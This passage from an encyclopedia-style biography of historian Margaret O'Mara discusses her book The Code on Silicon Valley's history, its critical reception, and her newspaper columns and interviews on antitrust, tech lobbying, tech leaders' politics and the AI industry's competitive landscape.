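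But at about the same time, the Labor Department changed another rule, allowing pension funds to put some of their money into risky young companies. Pension funds pay no capital gains tax, so the new rate did not affect them directly, yet their share of new money in independent venture partnerships rose from 15 percent in 1978 to 39 percent in 1987. The share from individuals, who did pay the tax, fell from 32 percent to 12 percent. In 1979, the first full year of the lower rate, individuals committed $59 million, down from $113 million the year before. Poterba calculated that if Congress had never cut the tax, and individuals had kept investing at their 1977 level, the industry would have been only 12 percent smaller in 1987.

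Poterba still thought a lower capital gains tax might persuade an engineer to give up a salary for shares in a start-up, and that this effect was probably larger than the effect on investors. He also noted that the American pool of venture money grew almost fivefold between 1976 and 1986, while Canada's did not even double. The Congressional Research Service saw no apparent relationship between the tax and venture investment, because investment did not fall when Congress raised the rate again in 1986. But its own table shows that venture capital's share of all investment rose in 1987, dropped by more than two-thirds by 1991, and then recovered with the rate still at 28 percent. The service admitted that figures like these probably cannot settle the question.

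O'Mara said on Good Authority that tax breaks and other measures sped up both investment and the creation of wealth in the Valley. Her claim about wealth is well supported, since people who sold shares kept more of the money. The pension rule explains the faster investment better than the tax cut does.

### Japan and the internet

In the early 1980s Japanese companies were beating American chipmakers, and the Valley's chief executives went to Washington to ask for changes in trade policy. Robert Noyce, a founder of both Fairchild and Intel, led their trade association. Robyn Klinger-Vidra, who reviewed *The Code* for LSE, highlights a September 1982 report in which a California commission praised the state's spirit of risk-taking and also wanted government to do "whatever is necessary" to keep its industries ahead. The chipmakers eventually got Sematech, a research consortium that companies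 and the government funded jointly to match a successful Japanese one.

Steve Jobs went to Washington in 1982 and offered to give every school in the country a computer if Congress gave Apple a large tax deduction. The House passed the bill, but the Senate never did. California passed its own version, and Apple put almost 10,000 computers in the state's schools, which helped it win the education market.

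Zschau entered Congress after the 1982 election and said that his industry had "never asked for government help". McCray treats this as hypocrisy or amnesia, which is reasonable, since Zschau had led the tax campaign four years earlier. But someone who thinks of taxes as the government taking his money may not count a tax cut as help, and O'Mara's account makes it easier to see how an intelligent man could believe this.

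In the 1990s the Valley benefited more from federal restraint than from federal money. The internet had begun as a Defense Department project and had been closed to business for most of its history. As a senator, Al Gore sponsored legislation that expanded the network's capacity and helped open it to commerce. As vice president he led the work on rules for the network, and the administration's plan left private industry to build most of it. Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House, was just as enthusiastic. O'Mara recalls that leaving internet companies alone was one of the few things the two parties agreed on. In 1996 their main worry about the internet was children seeing pornography, and the law they passed that year also protected websites from liability for what their users posted.

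John Perry Barlow, a writer and former lyricist for the Grateful Dead, was so angry about the law that he declared cyberspace independent of all governments. McCray points out that federal research had produced the standards that made cyberspace possible.

The dot-com boom followed, and then Google and Facebook. O'Mara told History News Network that few people could have anticipated the harmful consequences in the early 1990s. The Nation, however, quotes a warning from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an advocacy group, that a handful of corporations might take over the network. Politicians had heard similar worries about privacy in the 1960s. The New Republic mentions O'Mara's observation that the Privacy Act of 1974 limited what the federal government could do with personal information but did not cover private companies.

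### Ann Hardy and the "grade-A men"

From the 1950s well into the 1980s, the Valley was small and rather dull. Restaurants stopped serving by 8:30, and people in the industry met at their children's Little League games. Investors backed men they knew, or men who resembled earlier successes. Arthur Rock, one of the best-known investors, looked for a "grade-A man". About nine in ten venture investments fail, O'Mara says, so investors were reluctant to take what they saw as the added risk of backing anyone else. Companies also hired their employees' friends. These habits made it easy to assemble new companies quickly, but they also kept most outsiders from joining.

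In the 1950s, Ann Hardy's college adviser, who chaired the chemistry department, would not let her major in chemistry, according to the Computer History Museum. She then took a six-week course at IBM, which promised the top tenth of the class sales jobs, the best in the company. When she did well enough to earn one, managers decided that the promise could not apply to women, according to the museum's *If Discrimination, Then Branch*.

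Hardy became a programmer instead and worked on software for IBM's Stretch supercomputer. At the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory she learned about time-sharing, which let many people use one large computer at once. In 1966 she persuaded Tymshare, a new time-sharing company, to hire her to write its operating system. She became an executive there and later started her own company.

Hardy's career fits O'Mara's account of programming. Employers first saw programming as routine, almost clerical work and gave much of it to women, while the prestige and the money were in hardware. A shortage of programmers kept the field partly open to women into the early 1980s. Although Hardy was exceptionally able, she still needed a job that men undervalued to get started.

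Most women in the early Valley worked in its factories. Many had picked or canned fruit before the orchards disappeared, and a disproportionate number were Asian American or Latina. The companies fought unions and seldom gave these workers stock. O'Mara also includes the engineers' wives, who made their husbands' long hours possible by running their households.

Reviewers disagreed about how well the book covers women and minorities. Stephen Mihm, in a *New York Times* review excerpted by Book Marks, called the thread on misogyny one of the book's strongest. McCray thought the women and minorities in the "Arrivals" sections remained decorative, and was surprised that prominent executives such as Meg Whitman of eBay and Carly Fiorina of Hewlett-Packard were missing. *The New Republic*'s reviewer wanted factory workers to have a more central place in the book. Including Whitman and Fiorina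 would have shown women with power but added little to the explanation of why so few women had it.

### Reception

The *Financial Times* and *Publishers Weekly* named *The Code* one of the year's best books, and it was a finalist for the Lukas Prize, an American award for nonfiction. In its review, *Publishers Weekly* praised the "gloriously human face" that O'Mara put on the history of computing.

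McCray called *The Code* a very good and sometimes excellent narrative. He noted that academic historians already knew about the government's role, and thought O'Mara's main contribution was on tax and immigration law. He wanted more analysis among the anecdotes and more direct criticism, for example of the toxic chemicals that chipmakers left in the ground. Santa Clara County has 29 sites on the federal Superfund cleanup list, more than any other county.

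The Nation's reviewer was harsher, accepting the account of government but finding the tone too heroic for an industry that had done so much damage. O'Mara mentions that Jeff Bezos kept driving an old Honda after he became a billionaire, but leaves out his reported advice that Amazon should approach small publishers as a cheetah would pursue a sickly gazelle. The book also includes little about Edward Snowden's revelations of government surveillance or about Uber's drivers.

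O'Mara has said that she wanted neither to cheer for the industry nor to "burn it all down", and that historians should not write jeremiads. That is a fair defense of her tone but a weaker defense of how she handles the gazelle, because how a company treats weaker firms is part of the political history she set out to write.

### Why the Valley and not Boston

The hardest question for O'Mara is still why the Valley outgrew Boston. Boston also had federal money and great universities, it had easier access to investors, and in the 1950s it looked more likely to become the capital of computing. The 1978 tax cut and the internet rules of the 1990s applied there too. *Cities of Knowledge* left Boston out, but *The Code* offers an answer.

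O'Mara now stresses how much Boston and Silicon Valley shared. People moved back and forth between MIT and Stanford, and much of the money stayed in the East until the 1980s. The decisive shift came late in that decade, when Boston's minicomputer makers, Digital and Wang, declined. The end of the Cold War then hurt Boston more because by then it depended more on defense. The Valley had investors, lawyers and former founders ready to start another generation of companies, and its long experience with small electronics and communications suited the commercial internet. She says Boston "didn't have a second act", though it later did well in biotechnology.

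In O'Mara's account, public money got the Valley started and the local network kept it going, so federal spending matters less to the later chapters than a quick summary of the book suggests. Her view of the network brings her close to Saxenian, whose explanation also rested on how people in the Valley worked together.

O'Mara calls the early Valley an "entrepreneurial Galapagos", where unusual kinds of law firms and investors evolved far from the centers of finance and government. McCray objects that the Valley was never isolated. It depended on Washington, on eastern banks and on companies based elsewhere, and Shockley's own laboratory belonged to a firm in Pasadena. He is right about the metaphor, and O'Mara's remarks about Boston support him. But her argument doesn't need the metaphor, since lawyers and investors could specialize in start-ups while taking money and orders from the East.

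O'Mara's claim that Boston lacked venture capitalists who would back the next generation is a more serious problem. Poterba cites a study of technology start-ups in New England between 1975 and 1986, in which venture capital firms supplied 79 percent of the equity and private individuals the rest. Boston's founders could evidently find venture money. If the Valley's investors made the difference, it must have been because of what they did after they invested, and O'Mara's evidence for that is mostly stories of particular companies.

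## Newspaper columns and public views on technology companies and AI

O'Mara began writing for the opinion section of *The New York Times* in 2018, the year before *The Code* came out. Her curriculum vitae lists her as a contributor from then on and a contributing opinion writer from 2019 to 2021, with more than twenty pieces in total. The *Essays, articles, & op-eds* page of her website lists 21, dated from October 2018 to November 2022. Most are about technology companies and their owners, but she also wrote about Seattle in the first weeks of the coronavirus and about the city's police-free zone in June 2020. The page opens with a quotation from the playwright Tom Stoppard, who called journalism "a more immediate short-term weapon" for people who want to change the world.

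### Three columns in the Times

"Silicon Valley Can't Escape the Business of War" appeared in October 2018. Earlier that year, Google had pulled out of Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI for drone warfare, under pressure from its employees. The title is O'Mara's conclusion, which she based on the history she told at length in *The Code*. In that account, Silicon Valley grew by filling military orders, and the public did not notice how much of that work continued.

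Events since then support her. In *Silicon Valley was never pacifist; it just followed the customers* (2026), a *Salt Lake Tribune* essay that first ran in the *Times*, Sharon Weinberger, editor in chief of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes how Google was seeking Pentagon contracts again within a few years and in 2026 agreed to supply AI for the military's classified networks. Venture firms that once invested heavily in China now fund weapons companies. But Weinberger also points out that Apple, HP and other leading companies focused on consumers for more than three decades, so a company with enough other customers could evidently stay away from the Pentagon for a long time.

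In July 2019 the *Times* published "Letting the Internet Regulate Itself Was a Good Idea — in the 1990s", which O'Mara (2019) adapted from *The Code*. The federal government had tightly regulated radio, television and telephones, but in the 1990s Congress chose not to do the same with the internet. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shielded websites from liability for their users' posts. The dot-com companies were then outsiders asking Washington to protect them from the big cable and telephone companies, and O'Mara thinks Congress was wise to agree. Google and Facebook did not exist yet, and Amazon's website was less than a year old. By 2019, in her view, online platforms were becoming more powerful than all other media, so the old reason for leaving them alone no longer held.

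She also wanted lawmakers to listen to experts early. In 1966 Congress was worried about the federal government's mainframe computers. The computer scientist Paul Baran told a hearing that networks of computers would bring new dangers, because people could counterfeit information, copy it quickly and send it anywhere at little cost. He recommended encrypting all files, having outsiders carry out random audits, and building in ways to detect unusual requests for information. O'Mara thinks these measures could have changed the course of the online world.

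Baran's testimony is good evidence that an expert could foresee the problem decades ahead. It is less relevant to Section 230, passed in 1996, because his proposals dealt with privacy and security rather than responsibility for what users post. O'Mara told lawmakers to intervene again "with care", but she does not say in the column what should replace Section 230.

"The Last Days of the Tech Emperors?" came out a year later, after the heads of Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook testified before the House antitrust subcommittee in July 2020. The chairman, David Cicilline, a Democrat from Rhode Island, had called them emperors of the online economy. O'Mara was struck by how precise the questions were compared with a 2013 hearing, when senators who were supposed to be questioning Tim Cook about Apple's taxes drifted into praising its products.

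O'Mara compared the 2020 hearing to Senate hearings on car safety in the summer of 1965, when Robert Kennedy pressed General Motors on television about how little it spent on safety research. Ralph Nader, a young lawyer advising the committee, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* later that year. In 1966 Congress required seat belts and other safety features. O'Mara wrote that the 2020 hearing felt like "Big Tech's Ralph Nader moment" and that significant regulation might be closer than people thought.

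In the same column she gave several reasons why it might not happen. The four companies raised different and complicated problems, they had hired lobbyists, and the public kept using their products. Everyone could also see that cars killed people, whereas a skewed search result is hard to notice. Low (2020), in *Are These Really the Last Days of the Tech Emperors?*, a blog post that reprinted the column, added that all four companies had just beaten Wall Street's expectations for the quarter.

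Her doubts have proved more accurate than the comparison with car safety. Car safety went from hearings to a law in about a year, but in 2023 *PS Commentators Respond*, a Project Syndicate forum with Anu Bradford, Tim O'Reilly and others, opened with the editors' judgment that despite years of promises "progress never arrived". O'Mara had also written that the week of the hearing marked the end of Washington's love affair with tech. But in January 2025 all four men who had testified sat on the platform at Donald Trump's second inauguration.

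### Antitrust, regulation and lobbying

In July 2019, when Senator Elizabeth Warren was running for president on a promise to break up the big technology companies, O'Mara argued in *The Washington Post* that antitrust law could work without a breakup. History News Network's *How antitrust laws can save Silicon Valley* reprints her discussion of her main example, the telephone company AT&T.

In 1913 the government let AT&T run the telephone system as a regulated monopoly, because lawmakers thought only a single network could serve everyone. With no competition and plenty of government contracts, the company could afford a lot of research, and its Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947. AT&T then began moving into computers, and in 1949 the Justice Department sued it. The threat of a breakup led the company to charge less for its patents. Several of the people who had worked on the transistor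 left for other companies or started their own, including William Shockley, who went to Palo Alto.

The two sides settled in 1956. AT&T kept all its major businesses and its laboratory, but it had to license its existing patents, including those on the transistor, for free and its future ones for a modest fee. Critics complained that the company had got off lightly, and a company spokesman said the lost royalties would not significantly affect its revenues. O'Mara argues that the free licensing greatly helped Silicon Valley.

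The settlement was a consent decree, in which a company accepts binding conditions and the government ends its case. In her *Times* column on the internet, O'Mara finds the same pattern at IBM and Microsoft. IBM also had to license important technology under a decree from the mid-1950s. Microsoft was not broken up after its antitrust case, but it became more cautious, which gave newer companies room to grow.

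In KQED's *The Broligarchy Pt 2*, a podcast interview from April 2025, O'Mara said there would be no silicon in the Valley without the condition that the Justice Department imposed on AT&T. This claim is too strong, because by her own account AT&T cut its prices and Shockley left while the case was still going on. The lawsuit may help explain how the first chip company got to Palo Alto, but the settlement came too late to do so.

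A harder problem is that O'Mara's remedy may not work on today's companies. AT&T's competitors needed its patents, and a court could order it to share them. A social network is powerful mostly because everyone already uses it. In Project Syndicate's *Big Tech Cannot Be Regulated*, the economist Yanis Varoufakis argues that regulators who tried to break up Facebook or TikTok would face enraged users, who are there because the platforms are universal. O'Mara avoids part of this objection because her remedy does not require a breakup, but no patent would let a newcomer compete with Facebook.

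Her argument fits Google better. Furlong (2024), in *The Consequences of Big Tech's Unchecked Consolidation of Power*, reported that a federal judge had found Google to be a monopolist that shut out competitors and overcharged advertisers. In September 2025 the same judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to share some search data with competitors. This remedy is much closer to the AT&T settlement than to a breakup, although it is too early to say whether it will lead to new companies as that settlement did.

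Other critics think antitrust is too slow. In the German Marshall Fund's *To Make the Tech Sector Competitive, Antitrust Is Only Half the Answer*, a campaigner with more than thirty years' experience of telephone and media companies says that enforcement often arrives after competition has died and has worked only alongside strong regulation. O'Mara's example took seven years from lawsuit to settlement. She would probably accept much of this argument, since she also wants Congress to update the rules for the internet. The American Action Forum objects to antitrust intervention itself, calling the benefits for consumers dubious and the potential harm real.

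O'Mara argues that people who fear regulation have the Valley's history wrong. She told KQED that innovation is in more danger when a few companies and a few people hold all the power. The history is good evidence against the belief that regulation as such kills innovation. But it does not show whether a particular new rule would help, and her examples are all cases in which the industry went on to prosper.

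She has also written about the growth of the industry's lobbying. According to her column on the tech emperors, Microsoft had one employee in Washington before its 1998 antitrust case, and he worked out of the back of his car. Microsoft learned from the case to take regulators seriously, and it later escaped much of the scrutiny that its peers faced. By 2020 the other big companies had learned from this and had some of the best-funded lobbying operations in the capital.

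In August 2024, O'Mara discussed tech lobbying with Brody Mullins, a journalist and the author of a history of lobbying, on the Center for Humane Technology podcast episode *Tech's Big Money Campaign is Getting Pushback*. The podcast introduced tech as the second-biggest lobbying power in Washington and said this had not been true ten years earlier. That growth complicates her antitrust argument, because the companies that most need restraining are now also the best able to prevent it.

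### Technology leaders and the second Trump administration

O'Mara told KQED that Silicon Valley's leaders have changed parties before. In the 1980s many were Republicans, because the party favored business and low taxes and the Reagan administration included enough Californians to speak up for the chipmakers. In the 1990s social conservatives became more prominent among Republicans, while Bill Clinton and Al Gore courted the internet companies. Good relations with the Democrats lasted through Barack Obama's presidency but soured under Joe Biden, whose administration brought antitrust cases, supported union drives at technology companies and said openly that tech was too big.

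In O'Mara's view, technology executives moved toward Trump for reasons of both business and ideology, "all bound up together". They wanted to protect their companies, but they also felt wronged because they believed they had built products people loved, and now politicians who did not understand the technology wanted to regulate it. O'Mara thinks they were right about the politicians, since members of Congress have repeatedly shown deep ignorance of the subject. The executives also resented employees who organized over working conditions and diversity when, as the executives saw it, they should have been building the next great thing.

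The podcast's host, Morgan Sung, asked which label best described the alliance. O'Mara rejected "technocracy", which means bringing experts into government, as Franklin Roosevelt did in the 1930s. She thought "techno-libertarianism" fit poorly because libertarians want government to leave people alone, and this administration was banning particular words from government websites. She was also wary of "techno-fascism", the historian Janis Mimura's term for Japanese rule in Manchuria in the 1930s, where technocrats ran large bureaucracies that forced industrial development on a colonized population. O'Mara agreed that authoritarian governments had often favored technologists, but she found the people around Trump too hostile to bureaucracy for the comparison to work.

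She preferred the term "techno-optimism", the belief that more technology is better, which in Silicon Valley often goes with a suspicion of government officials. Sung brought up a manifesto for this belief that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published in 2023. In it, Andreessen lists regulation, tech ethics and social responsibility among the enemies of progress, and O'Mara pointed out that he also blames diversity programs and pressure from employees. She sees the same outlook among backers of new cities outside the reach of existing governments, who want to replace government rather than improve it. The term describes these people's beliefs about technology better than it explains their politics, because plenty of techno-optimists supported Clinton and Obama.

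A month before the interview, O'Mara lectured on the same subject at the Munk School in Toronto. *U.S. Politics and Big Tech Power* (2025), a blog post by someone who admired the lecture, summarizes her as saying that the industry criticizes government intervention except when the industry needs it. One example was the 2023 rescue of Silicon Valley Bank, which helped sustain the start-up economy. The lecture also covered technology leaders' checks of $1 million or more to presidential inauguration committees.

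Weinberger's explanation is simpler than O'Mara's mixture of motives, but it covers fewer of the cases. Weinberger thinks the Valley's values never changed and that its leaders moved toward Trump and the Pentagon because China had closed its market to many of them while the military was buying. This accounts well for Google but less well for Peter Thiel, who backed Trump in 2016, long before most of the industry saw any profit in it. It also doesn't easily explain the AI company Anthropic, which got into a dispute with the Pentagon over the military's use of its models.

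### The Gilded Age comparison

O'Mara is now researching the Gilded Age, according to the *Northwestern Magazine* feature "America's New Gilded Age". The comparison in the title is between two periods in which new industries made a few people enormously rich and gave them great political influence. She had already written about the end of the first Gilded Age in *Pivotal Tuesdays*, which covers the 1912 candidates' debate over what to do about the trusts. In 2023 she gave a talk at Stanford on the billionaires of the American West.

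She thinks the two periods differ. When KQED asked her about the executives at Trump's inauguration, she said that John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie had not attended William McKinley's. It was new for a president to display his closeness to rich men so openly. But the periods may differ more in display than in influence, since Rockefeller's Standard Oil gave about $250,000 to McKinley's campaign in 1896.

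The historian Gabriel Winant rejects the comparison. In *The New Gilded Age*, he grants that both periods have high inequality and weak workers, but calls these likenesses superficial in many ways. In the first Gilded Age, capital was accumulating so fast that American industry could not get enough workers. In the supposed second one, the economy has been pushing people out of formal jobs, especially in industry. The current period also follows the welfare programs and strong industrial economy of the mid-twentieth century, parts of which survive. Winant thinks talk of a new Gilded Age reduces American history to a swing between reaction and reform, when each period builds on what the previous one left behind.

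Winant was criticizing a popular idea rather than O'Mara, and much of her work is cumulative in the way he recommends. *The Code* explains today's companies through Cold War contracts, tax laws and the internet rules of the 1990s, none of which existed in Rockefeller's time. His objection matters more when someone uses the Gilded Age comparison to predict a new Progressive Era. O'Mara's 2020 column made a similar prediction based on the car-safety hearings of 1965, and it has not come true so far.

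### Artificial intelligence

O'Mara's comments on AI are about companies, competition and cities, and there is no known statement of her views on AI alignment or catastrophic risk.

O'Mara's clearest prediction was that AI would make the dominant technology companies stronger than ever. She made it in "Big Tech, But Bigger", which Project Syndicate published on March 11, 2024. O'Mara (2024) began with a November 1991 issue of *Time* about California's failing economy and political quarrels. A few years later, the commercial internet ended the technology industry's slump. The AI boom looked to her like a similar recovery, except that the internet had upended the industry.

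*Why the AI boom Is unlike the dot-com boom*, a December 2025 article by the journalist David Streitfeld, says that Microsoft, Google and Meta finance and control AI and are in no danger of collapse. Furlong likewise expected power to stay with a few companies because they were hoarding the infrastructure that AI needs.

As of December 2026, the prediction looks about half right. O'Mara was right that AI would not displace the established technology giants, but she seems to have underestimated how much room it would leave for newcomers. The strongest public AI models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and only Google was a giant before the boom. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI has depended on Microsoft for money and computing power, and Anthropic on Amazon and Google, so the older companies profit even when a newer one has the best model.

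In February 2025, Marketplace asked O'Mara whether DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had just alarmed American investors, could displace OpenAI and Anthropic (*Will DeepSeek disrupt American AI's first-mover advantage?*, 2025). The program's examples of pioneers that lost their lead were Netscape, an early web browser maker, and Friendster, an early social network. Netscape is a good warning because it lost its lead even though, as O'Mara told KQED, its sale of shares 14 months after its founding started the dot-com boom.

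The comparison with Netscape fits competition among American companies better than competition with China. OpenAI lost much of its advantage from being first, but mainly to Anthropic and Google. DeepSeek has not overtaken it, and in December 2026 the best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones, although they lead among models that anyone can download and run.

In July 2025 O'Mara appeared on *Is AI the new electricity?*, an episode of the Seattle station KUOW's business podcast, to look for lessons in the history of electricity. Microsoft had made the comparison, and was spending $4 billion to bring AI to millions of people. Factories needed decades to reorganize their work around electric motors, so even very fast progress in AI by the end of 2026 cannot show that its economic effects will be as large as electricity's.

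The podcast recording on Seattle and San Francisco that Bishop introduced in October 2026 connected AI with one of O'Mara's oldest subjects as a commentator, technology companies and their cities. She had been writing about it since at least 2008, when she covered Amazon's move into central Seattle for the local news site Crosscut. In a 2018 *Times* column, she wrote a warning from Seattle to the places competing for Amazon's second headquarters.
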